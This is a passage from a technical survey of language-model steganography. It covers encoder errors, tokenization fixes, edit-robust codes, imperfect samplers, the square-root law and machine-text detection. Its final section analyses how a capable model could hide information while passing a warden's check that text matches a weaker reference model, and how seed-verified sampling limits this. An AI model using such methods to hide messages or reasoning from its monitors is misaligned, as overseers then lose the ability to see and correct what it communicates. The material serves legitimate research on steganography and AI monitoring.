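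The warden's check is much weaker if Alice supplies the seed. She can try seeds until one produces a text that hides her message, and the warden will still confirm every token when he recomputes the text. This is rejection sampling with whole texts, so hiding 20 bits takes about a million tries. She can do the same with the warden's own numbers if he lets her discard a text and ask for another. Choosing among 256 verified texts lets her hide about 8 bits, so he has to check the discarded attempts as well.

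Verified random numbers also give the warden a strong test against a sender who is only the model, even if he never sees its probabilities. He feeds the same numbers to a trusted copy of the cover distribution and compares the tokens. Suppose the suspect model hides a 0 with the one-bit coupling, so that token a takes up the interval from 0 to 0.8 and d takes up the rest. A draw of 0.62 now gives a instead of b. The two outputs differ for half of all possible draws, and reordering the pieces cannot reduce this share, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5. If ten tokens each hide one bit, the chance of no mismatch is at most 1 in 1,024. A single mismatch would be proof, provided that both computations agree exactly when nobody is hiding anything.

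Even with a perfect check of the random draw, Alice can still send information through the prompt she chooses, the time she sends the letter and, if the rules allow, the point where she ends it. A warden who may edit the letters can instead replace her text with a fresh draw, which destroys any message hidden in her original text without him learning whether there was one.

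## Where the guarantee fails in practice: software errors and edited text

The security proofs assume an encoder that samples from exact probabilities, and Bob can decode only if he reproduces every step of the encoding. Real programs meet both requirements only approximately. Some errors change the distribution of Alice's text, which can expose her, while others make the text no more suspicious but prevent Bob from decoding it.

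### Rounded probabilities

A computer stores each random draw in a limited number of bits, k, so there are 2ᵏ possible draws. The number that land in a token's piece can differ from the ideal number by up to one, so each token's probability is off by at most 2⁻ᵏ. For a vocabulary of N tokens, the total variation distance is at most ½N × 2⁻ᵏ per token of text.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 16-bit draws, this bound is 0.38 per token, which is too large to protect anyone. With 32-bit draws it is about 6 in a million per token, or 0.6 percent over a letter of 1,000 tokens. With 64-bit draws it falls to about one in a trillion for the whole letter.

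Longer draws don't help a scheme that keeps narrowing a single interval. Yan and Murawaki point out that plain arithmetic and range coding distort the probabilities noticeably once the interval is small. When Alice encoded 101001 by arithmetic coding, only three messages were still possible after "bc". One leads to a, one to b and one to c, so in her text each of these letters follows "bc" a third of the time, and d never does. Rotating the number before every token removes this distortion if the program carries enough digits.

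The ordinary sampler also rounds its probabilities. If Alice's encoder starts from the same rounded values and calculates exactly from there, the rounding is part of the cover distribution and doesn't weaken the security guarantee.

### A shortened vocabulary

Truncation can do much more damage than rounding. Suppose innocent letters use all four tokens, but Alice's program drops d to save time. The other tokens each become more likely by a factor of 1/0.9, so every token she sends gives the warden 0.15 bits of evidence. After 66 tokens without a d, he has 10 bits. If the dropped tokens held only 2 percent of the probability, he would need about 340 tokens.

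*Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the cover as the distribution left after truncation, on the grounds that innocent users commonly truncate too. This is sound only if those users choose the same truncation settings as Alice.

### One text, several token sequences

Alice's program produces tokens, but she sends Bob characters, and his software may split them into different tokens. Suppose the four tokens are "some" (a), "anything" (b), "any" (c) and "no" (d). If Alice draws "any" and then "thing", Bob's software will probably read the single token "anything". He then extracts the wrong bits at this position and computes the wrong probabilities at every later one.

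Generated text often produces different tokens when it is tokenized again. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, generated 1,000 texts for each model and length and retokenized them. At 100 tokens, 17.7 percent of Llama 2's English texts and 18.1 percent of Qwen2.5's Chinese texts produced different tokens. At 400 tokens, the shares were 53.0 and 66.4 percent, although fewer than 1 token in 150 was affected. With a 128-bit hidden message, the extraction error rates were about 10 and 7 percent.

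Error-correcting codes work poorly here because one wrong split can corrupt everything after it. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) examined nearly 30,000 transmissions and found at least three further bit errors after the first in 45.3 percent of the mismatched cases. As with iMEC, Alice could discard the letters that fail to decode, but if 10 percent failed, the total variation distance could be as high as 0.1.

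Another option is to remove the troublesome tokens before encoding. The simplest version deletes every token that is a prefix of another candidate, so "any" would disappear from Alice's letters. Yan and Murawaki delete only tokens that would split differently at that point in the text. These tokens held 0.18 percent of the probability among the 64 most likely candidates for Llama 2, and 1.8 percent for Qwen2.5. If those shares were the same at every position, the warden would need about 3,800 tokens of Llama 2's output to gather 10 bits of evidence, but only about 375 tokens of Qwen2.5's.

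*SyncPool*, the method of Qi and colleagues, leaves every probability unchanged. For each token, Alice does the following:

1. She puts tokens into the same group if one begins another. Here "any" and "anything" form a group with probability 0.5, while "some" (0.4) and "no" (0.1) stand alone.
2. She uses a secure encoder, such as Discop, to choose a group. Her message affects only this choice.
3. If the group has several tokens, she picks one with a random number that Bob can also compute. "Anything" gets 60 percent of the draws and "any" gets 40 percent.

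"Any" therefore appears with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as in the model. When Bob reads "anything", he can't yet tell which token Alice used, but both possible tokens are in the same group, so he can extract the hidden bits. He then computes the shared number. If it selects "any", he removes those three letters from the text and continues with "thing".

The price is capacity. In this example the usable entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.36 bits per token. Qi and colleagues measured the following rates for Discop, in bits per token:

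| Tokens kept (top-k) | Llama 2, English, alone | Llama 2, with SyncPool | Baichuan2, Chinese, alone | Baichuan2, with SyncPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| 64 | 1.58 | 0.85 | 2.98 | 2.46 |
| 256 | 1.81 | 0.39 | 3.99 | 3.05 |

Between 1.7 and 6.3 percent of the hidden bits were wrong without SyncPool, and none were wrong with it. But for English, SyncPool's capacity falls as the vocabulary grows. I suspect it would be very low with the full vocabulary, where the token for a single letter can put every word that starts with that letter into one group. This gives Alice a reason to truncate the vocabulary, which is dangerous if nobody else does. The later method of Feng and colleagues recovers part of the lost capacity.

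In *Steganography Without Modification* (2026), Alice samples as before, and Bob follows the text through the model, opening a new branch wherever more than one token fits. But he has to run the model on every branch, and he needs some way to recognize the right one, such as a checksum in the message.

### Two machines, slightly different probabilities

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If Alice and Bob use different kinds of graphics processor, the processors may add in different orders and produce slightly different probabilities from the same model.

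Suppose the boundary between a and b is at 0.4 on Alice's machine and 0.400001 on Bob's. In a scheme like Discop, this matters only if a draw lands in the gap. With three such boundaries, at least one of Alice's draws would land in a gap in about 0.3 percent of 1,000-token letters. Range coding is far more fragile because it treats a 128-bit message as one number between 0 and 2¹²⁸. The same gap shifts Bob's result by up to about 3 × 10³² units, and he has to be within half a unit to recover the message.

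The safest fix is to use identical hardware and software on both machines, or a model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter. Rounding the probabilities to four decimal places would hide most of the differences, but if the two machines' values differ by 0.000001, about one probability in a hundred would still round differently. Rounding also changes the distribution, so the innocent sampler would have to use the rounded probabilities too. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* avoids the problem with a decoder that doesn't run the model.

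### Where the text ends

A letter that ends exactly when the hidden message does can reveal that Alice is hiding something. This can happen with Meteor's published algorithm, and SyncPool's main loop also stops when the message ends. Both can be fixed by giving the letter a fixed length, or by continuing to sample normally after the message is complete until the model ends the text.

Alice's message may not fit in one letter. At full efficiency, 128 bits take about 70 tokens of the four-token model. If the model ends the letter after 50 tokens, Alice has to send the rest in her next letter. She can't throw the short letter away and try again, because her letters would then be longer on average than everyone else's.

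### What the warden may change

The repairs so far assume that Bob receives exactly the text Alice sent. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) notes that the existing fixes for tokenization don't account for deliberate edits. Changing a single word alters the context used to compute every later probability. When *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* flipped 1 percent of the bits that represent the tokens, none of the texts from Meteor or Discop decoded correctly.

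No scheme can survive arbitrary changes, so Hopper and colleagues limit the warden with a *relation*, a list of the document substitutions he may make. He may not drop or reorder documents. The number δ measures the strength of such a warden. Each document he might deliver has a total, the sum of the cover probabilities of all the documents he could have replaced with it, and δ is the largest of these totals.

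Suppose he may exchange b and c but must deliver a and d unchanged. If he delivers b or c, Alice may have written either one, and their probabilities add up to 0.5. The total is 0.4 for a and 0.1 for d, so δ, the largest total, is 0.5. If δ were 1, he could deliver the same document whatever Alice wrote, and Bob would learn nothing.

Hopper and colleagues prove that a scheme designed to work for every cover and every relation with a given δ can carry at most log₂(1/δ) bits per document. In their proof, each document is a random string of bits, and the warden may flip a few of them. If documents have seven bits and the warden flips at most one, any delivered string could have come from 8 of the 128 possible originals, so δ is 1/16 and the limit is 4 bits. The Hamming code, an error-correcting code, reaches this limit because it stores 4 bits in 7 and corrects one flip. Alice adds a shared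 random mask to make the code word look like an innocent string.

A particular cover can allow more than the general limit. When the warden may only swap b and c, that limit is 1 bit, but Alice can encode her message in the choice among a, d and the pair {b, c}, which has 1.36 bits of entropy. The general limit corresponds to the min-entropy of that choice.

For an arbitrary cover, Hopper and colleagues start with a scheme for one bit. Alice and Bob use their key to draw two documents from the cover, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Alice sends the one she needs, and Bob checks which of the two the warden could have changed into the document he received. The unsent document also fits with probability at most δ, and only then is Bob in doubt. With δ = 0.5, using 20 documents for one bit reduces this risk to about one in a million. A more complex version comes close to the limit of log₂(1/δ)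 by encoding blocks of bits and searching through the candidates that match. Both versions require Alice and Bob to get identical samples from the same seed and to know which changes the warden may make.

### Replacing the text with a fresh draw

If the warden may replace any document with any other, he can remove every hidden bit by discarding Alice's text and delivering a new draw from the cover distribution. The text Bob receives is then independent of Alice's message, so no code can recover the message. In this case δ is 1 and the limit is zero.

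Resampling changes the particular text that innocent users receive, though not its distribution. That is unacceptable in a personal letter, where the new sample might give a different date for a visit. It matters much less if the text is a model's answer to a prompt and any ordinary answer will do. To resample, the warden needs the same model, prompt and settings, and his own random numbers. If he resamples only half of the letters, Alice can still reach Bob by spreading a coded message over many of them.

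A warden who has to preserve a text's meaning can change only its wording. Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, call such changes re-randomization attacks. If the warden rewords the whole text independently of Alice's original wording, only the information carried by its meaning survives.

### Codes that survive substitutions

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes schemes in which Alice encodes her message as a redundant, random-looking codeword and biases each bit of the text towards the matching bit of the codeword. Edits then act like noise, which the code can correct.

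Much of the code's capacity goes to correcting noise present before any edit. If the next bit of text would be a 1 with probability 0.3, Alice can make it match the code word only 80 percent of the time without changing the text's distribution. A decoder that just reads the bits gets at most 0.28 bits of information from it. If the warden flips 10 percent of the bits at random, this falls to 0.17. A nearly certain bit, with probability 0.99, provides only about 0.0003 bits of information even in unedited text. Alice must also assume that noisy linear equations are hard to solve, which is a more specialized security assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

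*Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* uses a different method, in which Bob needs only the key and the text. Alice writes each token's number in binary and draws the digits one at a time. She numbers the four tokens 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the first digit is 0 with probability 0.7. To hide a 0, she gives digit 0 the interval from 0 to 0.7 and digit 1 the rest. To hide a 1, she reverses the order, so digit 1 gets the interval from 0 to 0.3.

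Bob knows the random draw r but not the boundary. If r is 0.9 and the digit is 1, this suggests that digit 1 was at the upper end and the hidden bit is 0. He adds cos(πr) to a running score for each digit 0 and subtracts it for each digit 1, so draws near 0.5 hardly count. Bob reads a clearly positive score as a hidden 0 and a clearly negative one as a hidden 1. Either order of the digits gives each its usual probability, so the choice of digits is as secure as the pseudorandom generator.

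Alice keeps hiding the same bit until the score passes a threshold. By the paper's formula, hiding one bit with a threshold of 1 percent takes roughly 60 tokens from the four-token model. At temperature 1, the measured rates were 44 bits per 1,000 tokens for Qwen2 and 1.7 for Llama 2. The recursive version of Discop carried 1,753 bits per 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.

Bob recovered 99.9 percent of the hidden bits when up to 7 percent of the token digits were flipped, and about 92 percent when 10 percent were. Replacing a token at random changes about half of its digits, so a 7 percent flip rate corresponds to replacing about one token in seven. For Qwen2, the proof covers flip rates only up to 4.9 percent, and the tests assume that Alice knows about the tampering and adjusts her threshold. The method has no defence against a warden who inserts or deletes a word, because Bob then matches the wrong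 random numbers to everything after it.

### Insertions, deletions and a diffusion model

*STEAD* handles insertions and deletions by switching to a *diffusion language model*, which starts with a row of blank positions and fills in several at a time, in any order. Tokens filled in during the same step don't depend on each other, so changing one doesn't alter the probabilities of the others.

Alice hides the same bits at every position in a step, using a separate shared random number for each position. She does this only if the step has at least three positions and each has at least one bit of min-entropy. Bob takes a majority vote across the positions. Once he knows the hidden bits, he can recompute the tokens Alice originally wrote and repair the text before moving to the next step. At positions without a message, he can recover the original token from the shared number alone. If a word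 is missing or has been added, he also searches the neighbouring positions.

The proof guarantees success only if the total number of edits is less than half the size of the smallest group of positions that carries a message. If that group has three positions, the guarantee covers only one edit in the whole text, because the warden might make all his edits there. Random edits are less harmful. With 10 percent of the words replaced by synonyms, *STEAD* still extracted more than 80 percent correctly, while the ordinary schemes failed almost completely.

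*STEAD* carried 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, about 1 percent of the available entropy. At that rate, a 128-bit key takes around 1,500 tokens. Its security is computational, like that of Discop, but it requires cover text from a diffusion model. Bob also needs the same model, prompt and settings as the sender, so small differences between their machines can still cause errors.

### Hiding bits in the meaning

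Perry and colleagues built two schemes. The first gives each message bit its own key. At every token, Alice picks one of the keys whose bit is 1 and slightly raises the probabilities of a pseudorandom set of tokens, determined by that key and the last few tokens. Bob counts how often the text uses each key's favoured tokens, and a surplus means the bit is 1.

This scheme recovered about 90 percent or more when the warden shuffled up to 20 percent of the text, but it began to fail when synonyms or paraphrasing changed more than 5 percent. It also needs very long texts. If the same few tokens recur in a letter under the same key, the scheme favours the same words again, and a warden could look for this. Perry and colleagues found few repeats of three or more tokens in texts of 100 tokens, but this scheme's much longer texts would contain more.

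The second scheme uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. A hash function turns the embedding into a bit, and passages with similar meanings usually give the same bit. Alice generates passages until one gives the bit she wants. After paraphrasing, the better of two hash functions returned the original bit 91.6 percent of the time in one test and 83.8 percent in a harder one. The scheme adds an error-correcting code to handle the bits that change.

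With the code, Bob recovered everything when up to 50 percent of the passages were shuffled or paraphrased, and 95 percent after synonym replacement at the same level. These rates come from only 20 texts with three-bit messages. The scheme needed about a hundredth as many tokens as the first and cost less than a cent per hidden byte.

*STEAD* accuses Perry and colleagues of neglecting security, which is the weak point of their method. Unlimited redrawing is safe only if the hash is balanced, meaning that it gives 0 and 1 equally often. A balanced hash takes two draws per bit on average, but their simpler hash took 2.82. If the imbalance were the same for every passage, one value would come up about 77 percent of the time in innocent text but only 50 percent of the time in text carrying an encrypted message. A warden who could compute the hash would then have 10 bits of evidence of a hidden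 message after about 40 passages. A secret key for the hash would make this test harder. The other hash took 2.03 draws, which is consistent with balance, but Perry and colleagues tuned it to corporate emails, and it may be less balanced on other text.

*Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* (2026) presents a method that also hides messages in sentence embeddings and lets the receiver resynchronize after an error. The paper still describes word- and sentence-level rewriting as an unresolved problem for current text schemes.

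## When the model is only an approximation of real communication

The security proofs assume that innocent text comes from the same model Alice uses. Suppose instead that the other prisoners write their own letters. Even if Alice's scheme is perfectly secure, the warden's largest possible advantage is then the total variation distance between model text and human text. Hiding a message doesn't add to this distance, so Alice would run the same risk by sending a letter from the model with nothing hidden in it.

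### A sampler with a short memory

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, studied one cause of such a gap, a sampler that ignores the distant past. They were concerned because earlier schemes had failed when the designer missed a correlation. For example, the last bit of each pixel value in a bitmap looks random, so for a long time designers replaced it with message bits. Other researchers then found that it correlates strongly with the first bit.

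Their sampler sees only the last α documents, where a document can again be a packet, a picture tile or a token. The definition rests on a test. An observer receives n documents, of which the first n − 1 come from the true channel. The last comes either from the true channel or from the best model that looks back only α documents. His advantage is

|Pr(he outputs 1 if the last document is from the model) − Pr(he outputs 1 if it is genuine)|.

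The channel is *α-memoryless* if this advantage is negligible for every efficient observer. It is *strictly* α-memoryless if no shorter memory would do.

With α = 0, the sampler ignores the past. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich suggest photographing a still scene several times and cutting each photograph into 8 × 8 pixel tiles. For each position, Alice chooses a tile that hashes to the bit she needs from one of the photographs, and she sends the composite picture. This is secure exactly when the small variations in neighbouring tiles are independent.

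A sampler that uses slightly too little of the history can miss a pattern that the warden detects. Suppose that each document is a single bit, with a 90 percent chance of being the sum of the two bits before it, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The last bit alone doesn't help predict the next one, so the best one-document sampler produces fair coin flips. Its single bits and neighbouring pairs have the right frequencies, but the sum rule holds only half the time, and each further bit gives the warden about 0.74 bits of evidence against Alice. After 14 further bits, he has odds of more than 1,000 to 1. A sampler that uses the last two bits makes no error.

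Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich put the short-memory sampler into von Ahn and Hopper's public-key scheme, which hides encrypted bits by rejection sampling. Let E be the largest advantage against the encryption, M the largest advantage in the memory test, and ε the bias of the public function. For n documents and L encrypted bits, they find that the warden's advantage is at most

E + nM + Lε

and at least

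M − E − nε.

The factor n appears in the upper bound because the sampler can err at every document. If the encryption is sound and the function is balanced, the scheme is therefore secure if and only if the channel is α-memoryless.

The printed proof of the lower bound skips a step. In the memory test, only the last document comes from the short-memory sampler, but in Alice's letter every document does. If the warden can run that sampler, he can supply the missing step with a second test that first replaces the last document of the suspect text with a fresh sample. At least one of the two tests keeps half the advantage, so M becomes M/2 and the conclusion still holds.

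Their game also gives the warden less freedom than usual, because he can't choose the history. A scheme secure after every history would contain a perfect sampler, which they assume Alice lacks. They prove the lower bound only for this scheme, though they expect the argument to work for any scheme that treats the cover as a black box.

### One document short

The theorem leaves open how much a short memory can weaken security. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich construct a channel in which forgetting a single document breaks security completely. Each document contains a fresh random number and a digital signature on that number and the α numbers before it. Anyone can check the signatures with a public key.

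If α = 2, the tenth document carries a signature on numbers 8, 9 and 10. A sampler that has only the ninth document as context must guess number 8, and its signature is valid only if the guess is right. The numbers are about 128 bits long, so the guess is almost always wrong.

The ninth document could still give number 8 away, because its signature covers numbers 7, 8 and 9. To prevent this, the signer first combines the numbers into

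g₁^(r₇) × g₂^(r₈) × g₃^(r₉)

and signs only the result, where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Since number 7 is unknown too, every value of number 8 remains equally likely.

Alice may also own a collection of q genuine texts. She can resend the opening of any of them, but splicing two together would make the signatures at the join invalid. The warden therefore asks for q + 1 texts and looks for a duplicate or an invalid signature. He catches her with probability close to 1, unless she can forge signatures or compute discrete logarithms, or the collection contains the same run of α numbers twice.

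The channel in this example is artificial, and human letters contain few checks this strict, but the example rules out any general guarantee that a small defect in the sampler causes only a small risk. Most letters fit within a modern language model's context, so forgetting is seldom the model's main defect. Its probabilities are wrong in other ways, but the lower bound applies to any defect, because a test that distinguishes the sampler's output from the true channel also detects Alice.

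### Declaring the model to be the cover

Kaptchuk and colleagues avoid the problem in Meteor by making the model's output the cover. They acknowledge that their stegotext is indistinguishable from honest model output but not from real communication. They also summarize the 2006 paper as proving that no sampler with limited history can perfectly imitate the true channel. This summary is too strong, because a limited history is enough for an α-memoryless channel. Ryabko and Ryabko also achieve perfect security on covers that depend on a fixed number of earlier symbols.

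Kaptchuk and colleagues defend the use of an approximate model in three ways. Real communication keeps changing and nobody can measure it exactly, so every scheme depends on the best available approximation. Models were improving, and might be convincing by the time censors suppressed encrypted traffic. And in some places, such as automated news articles, people already expected model output.

The third argument has become much stronger since 2021. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich remarked in a footnote that the output of a randomized algorithm can be sampled perfectly, but that sending it tends to arouse suspicion. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for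 their detectors' errors. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. If one page in 10,000 carried a hidden message, a warden who flagged all machine text would flag about 2,400 pages without a message for each page with one.

This share varies across websites. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages on the most central websites and 27.5 percent on the least central, and it was less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Their figure also includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised, which don't follow any model's own distribution. The other AI pages come from many models with different prompts and settings. Alice's proof covers one model with one prompt, so she needs a place where that model's output for that prompt is ordinary, as it would be if everyone knew that a certain weaker model wrote the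 texts.

A warden who expects human writing is harder to fool. In *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms* (2021), Bauer, Howes and colleagues built a system on GPT-2 for posting hidden messages on sites such as Twitter. They call closeness to the model's distribution an inadequate measure of security there, because the warden compares the posts with other people's posts. They therefore trained GPT-2 further on text from the platform and gave it a suitable opening for each message. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (2024) makes the same criticism of schemes that preserve the model's distribution, and reshapes that distribution to fit the kind of text the warden expects. Newer work on provable security has mostly kept Meteor's convention. Pang and Bai, for instance, measure every scheme against an ideal of ordinary random sampling from the model.

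The warden may even expect the letter to sound like Alice in particular. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, single Reddit comments with no list of candidate authors. It named the correct username for 31 percent of them, and for 69 percent of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. The study didn't test impostors, but if a model can recognize Alice's style that well, a letter in a generic human style may not pass as hers.

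### How a small gap adds up

Suppose each token of Alice's text gives the warden 0.01 bits of evidence, on average, that a model wrote it. If he knows both distributions and starts from even odds, he needs log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, to reach odds of 100 to 1. That takes about 660 tokens, or roughly 500 words.

The total evidence can vary considerably from the average. If the evidence from each token is small and independent, the total after 660 tokens has a standard deviation of about 4.4 bits, and about one in 16 of Alice's letters would still look more like a human's than a model's. The warden may also start out less suspicious. If he believes that one letter in 10,000 comes from the model, he needs about 20 bits to reach the same odds, or 2,000 tokens. He can overcome both problems by collecting more text, because the expected evidence grows in proportion to the text's length.

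The gap from human text to the model is the model's log loss minus the entropy of human text. Nobody knows that entropy, so nobody can calculate the gap exactly. But a warden with a better model can find a lower limit by subtracting his model's log loss from that of Alice's model. The unknown entropy cancels, and his model's own gap can't be negative, so Alice's gap is at least the difference. If her model has a loss of 4 bits per token on human letters and his has a loss of 3.9, her gap is at least 0.1 bits per token. He can also test a suspect letter by checking which of the two models gives it the higher probability.

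### The square-root law

Alice could start from a genuine cover and alter only part of it, as many schemes for hiding data in photographs do. She then faces a different limit, the *square-root law*, under which the amount she can safely hide grows with the square root of the cover's length.

Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, begins with a simple case. The cover consists of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. Alice and Bob use their key to choose a share β of the positions, and Alice replaces those bits with message bits that are 1 with a different probability q. For small β, the KL divergence from cover to stegotext is about

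nβ²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)),

in natural-logarithm units. The important part is the square on β. The warden doesn't know which positions Alice changed, so her changes mix with the untouched bits. Halving the share she changes cuts the evidence to a quarter. To keep nβ² constant as n grows, she has to shrink β in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of changed bits, βn, then grows with √n.

Let p be 0.4 and q be 0.5, so that each changed position carries one random message bit. If Alice allows a total divergence of 0.1 bits, the warden's chance of guessing correctly stays below 60 percent.

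| Cover (bits) | Bits Alice can hide | Share of the cover | Shift in the number of 1s | Normal variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 182 | 1.8% | 18 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,820 | 0.18% | 182 | 490 |
| 100,000,000 | 18,200 | 0.018% | 1,820 | 4,900 |

The last two columns show why the law holds. A warden who counts the 1s sees a shift of about a third of the normal variation in every row. If β shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the shift outgrows the variation, and Filler proves that the warden can eventually catch Alice by counting 1s, with arbitrarily few false alarms and missed detections.

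*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it. The proof assumes that Alice changes each element independently of the others and that her scheme isn't perfectly secure. Experiments on real images agree with the law. For F5, a scheme that alters the numbers stored in a JPEG file, the payload at a fixed detection error grew as the size of the cover to the power 0.53 or 0.54.

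The law limits the number of changes, but Alice can send more than one bit with each. With seven positions she can send three bits by changing at most one, because her choice of position also carries information. Filler notes that codes using this method raise the total message length to about √n × log n bits, still a vanishing share of the cover. The law doesn't apply to perfectly secure schemes, whose capacity grows in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt", since its proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and other models of steganography allow proportional growth.

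The survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) treats every practical scheme for digital media as imperfect, because nobody knows the exact statistics of photographs. Nobody knows the exact statistics of human writing either, but a sender who uses a language model is in a worse position than the law describes, because she replaces the whole text and β stays at 1. With a gap of 0.01 bits per token and the same total of 0.1 bits, she can send 10 tokens. At the four-token model's 1.85 bits of entropy per token, they carry about 18 hidden bits, and she can't safely hide more by writing a longer text.

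The square-root law would apply again if she wrote the letters herself and let the model choose only a few words, at positions the key determines. The model's errors would then be mixed in with her own words, as the changed bits are mixed in with the cover. But she would have to continue naturally after every word the model picked, and a 1,000-word letter would hold very little hidden data.

### How well detectors recognize machine text

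In 2021, Kaptchuk and colleagues expected an arms race between models and detectors, and it wasn't clear that detectors would keep up. So far they have, at least for the polished prose of chat models. Desai and colleagues tested 72 language models as detectors, with a simple prompt and no other tools. On an 860-document sample, accuracy at telling human from machine prose rose from 55 percent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Across the models tested, overall accuracy correlated strongly with general ability, so although better models may write more convincingly, the warden can also use them as better detectors.

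Ten of the models also classified the full collection of more than 36,000 documents, which averaged about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each detected 97 percent of the texts written entirely by a model. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by humans, and Pangram flagged none. Because Carbon's measured false-positive rate of 0.01 percent rests on a single error, its true rate could be several times higher.

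The results were less clear on newer and mixed texts. Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of 812 news articles published after its release that Pangram had classified as human. Some of these may be machine text, since nobody knows for certain who wrote them. When a model had written or polished a text based on a person's ideas, the leading closed models detected the machine prose only 77 to 81 percent of the time.

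Bauer and colleagues defended their system by arguing that covert posts might make up only 0.01 percent of a large platform, so nearly everything a detector flagged would be innocent. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent weakens that argument. In a million posts, 100 would be covert. A detector that catches 97 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others raises about 10,000 false alarms. If it wrongly flags only 0.01 percent, it raises about 100, and nearly half of the flagged posts are Alice's. Her best protection is then other people's machine-generated text. If 5 percent of the posts were harmless output from chat models, the detector would flag another 48,500, and only about one flagged post in 500 would be covert.

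Error rates for English don't carry over to other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4 percent of human passages. Other detectors, with thresholds set on human Kazakh text, kept false alarms near 1 percent but missed much of the machine text. Paraphrasing human text can also raise the false alarm rate. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Binoculars, an open detector set to flag 1 percent of human documents, flagged 14 percent after paraphrasing.

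The kind of model makes an even larger difference. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 continue human texts from their first sentence. On average, the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram rated the base model's continuations 96.7 and 98.8 percent likely to be human-written, compared with 30.3 and 17.1 percent for the instruction-tuned model's. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) found that the newer Pangram 4 also flags text from base models less often, and text from larger base models least often.

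Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning than to any lasting property of machine text. A good score from a commercial detector therefore doesn't show that the gap between base-model text and human writing is small. These detectors also have no information about which model Alice used, while the warden in the security definitions knows the model and can compute the probability of every token in her letter.

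## When a capable model must write like a weaker one

Commercial detectors have to work on text that could come from any model or from a person. Suppose the warden has an easier job. He has his own copy of one *reference model* and accepts a letter only if that model could have written it. Alice now stands for a much more capable model, together with the software that picks its tokens.

This rule seems to protect him in two ways. A letter that a weak model could have written shouldn't contain anything beyond that model's abilities, and Alice should find it hard to write in a style that isn't hers. Whether either protection works depends on what Alice knows and controls.

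### An exact match

Alice can get around the rule if three premises hold:

1. She can compute the reference model's next-token distribution after any text.
2. She controls the random draw.
3. Bob has a secret that the warden lacks.

A sender who can run the reference model herself doesn't need to imitate its style. She gives the model's probabilities to a perfectly secure encoder, which picks the tokens. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make a similar assumption, and their first theorem doesn't require the cover to come from the sender's own model.

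The letter contains the reference model's clumsy phrases and factual errors at their usual rates, because these are part of the distribution. A stronger detector doesn't help the warden, because no efficient test can distinguish these letters from the reference model's own.

The rule limits how much information Alice can hide, but not its content. At 3 bits of entropy per token, a 100-token letter carries at most 300 bits on average. Those bits could encode the answer to a problem that the reference model could never solve. A weaker reference model may raise the limit, since smaller models tend to have more entropy per token.

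### Losing the secret or the draw

Without the third premise, the warden can run Bob's decoder and read the message, so he needs no statistics at all.

If the second premise fails, he can check the letter token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for customers who want to know whether a company ran the model they paid for. The company and the customer agree on a random seed. The customer then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and computes which token the seed should have produced at each position. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched. The rest differed because the two machines rounded differently, and at those positions usually only two or three tokens were possible.

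This leaves Alice very little room to hide a message. Suppose that one token in 25 is a near-tie that rounding could settle either way, which would produce mismatches at about 2 percent of positions. She could hide one bit at each near-tie, or 4 bits per 100 tokens instead of 300 bits. She can't easily use the other positions, because the method also measures how far each mismatched token fell behind the expected one. With 300 tokens, it can detect almost without error a model whose weights the company has rounded to four bits.

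Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with tests that check only whether the text fits the model's distribution. A huge number of different texts pass such tests, and Alice encodes her message by choosing among them.

### Three checks on the text

A warden who has only the text can check in three ways whether the reference model could have written it. He can require the text to have a minimum probability under the model, check whether that probability is typical of the model's output, or compare many letters with the model's whole distribution.

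A *plausibility check* rejects any letter whose probability P is below a set minimum. A letter's *surprisal* is log₂(1/P). In the example, innocent letters have an average surprisal of 300 bits. The warden can't set the minimum probability at 2⁻³⁰⁰, because he would reject about half of them. If surprisal is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 bits, a minimum of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ rejects only about one innocent letter in 2,300.

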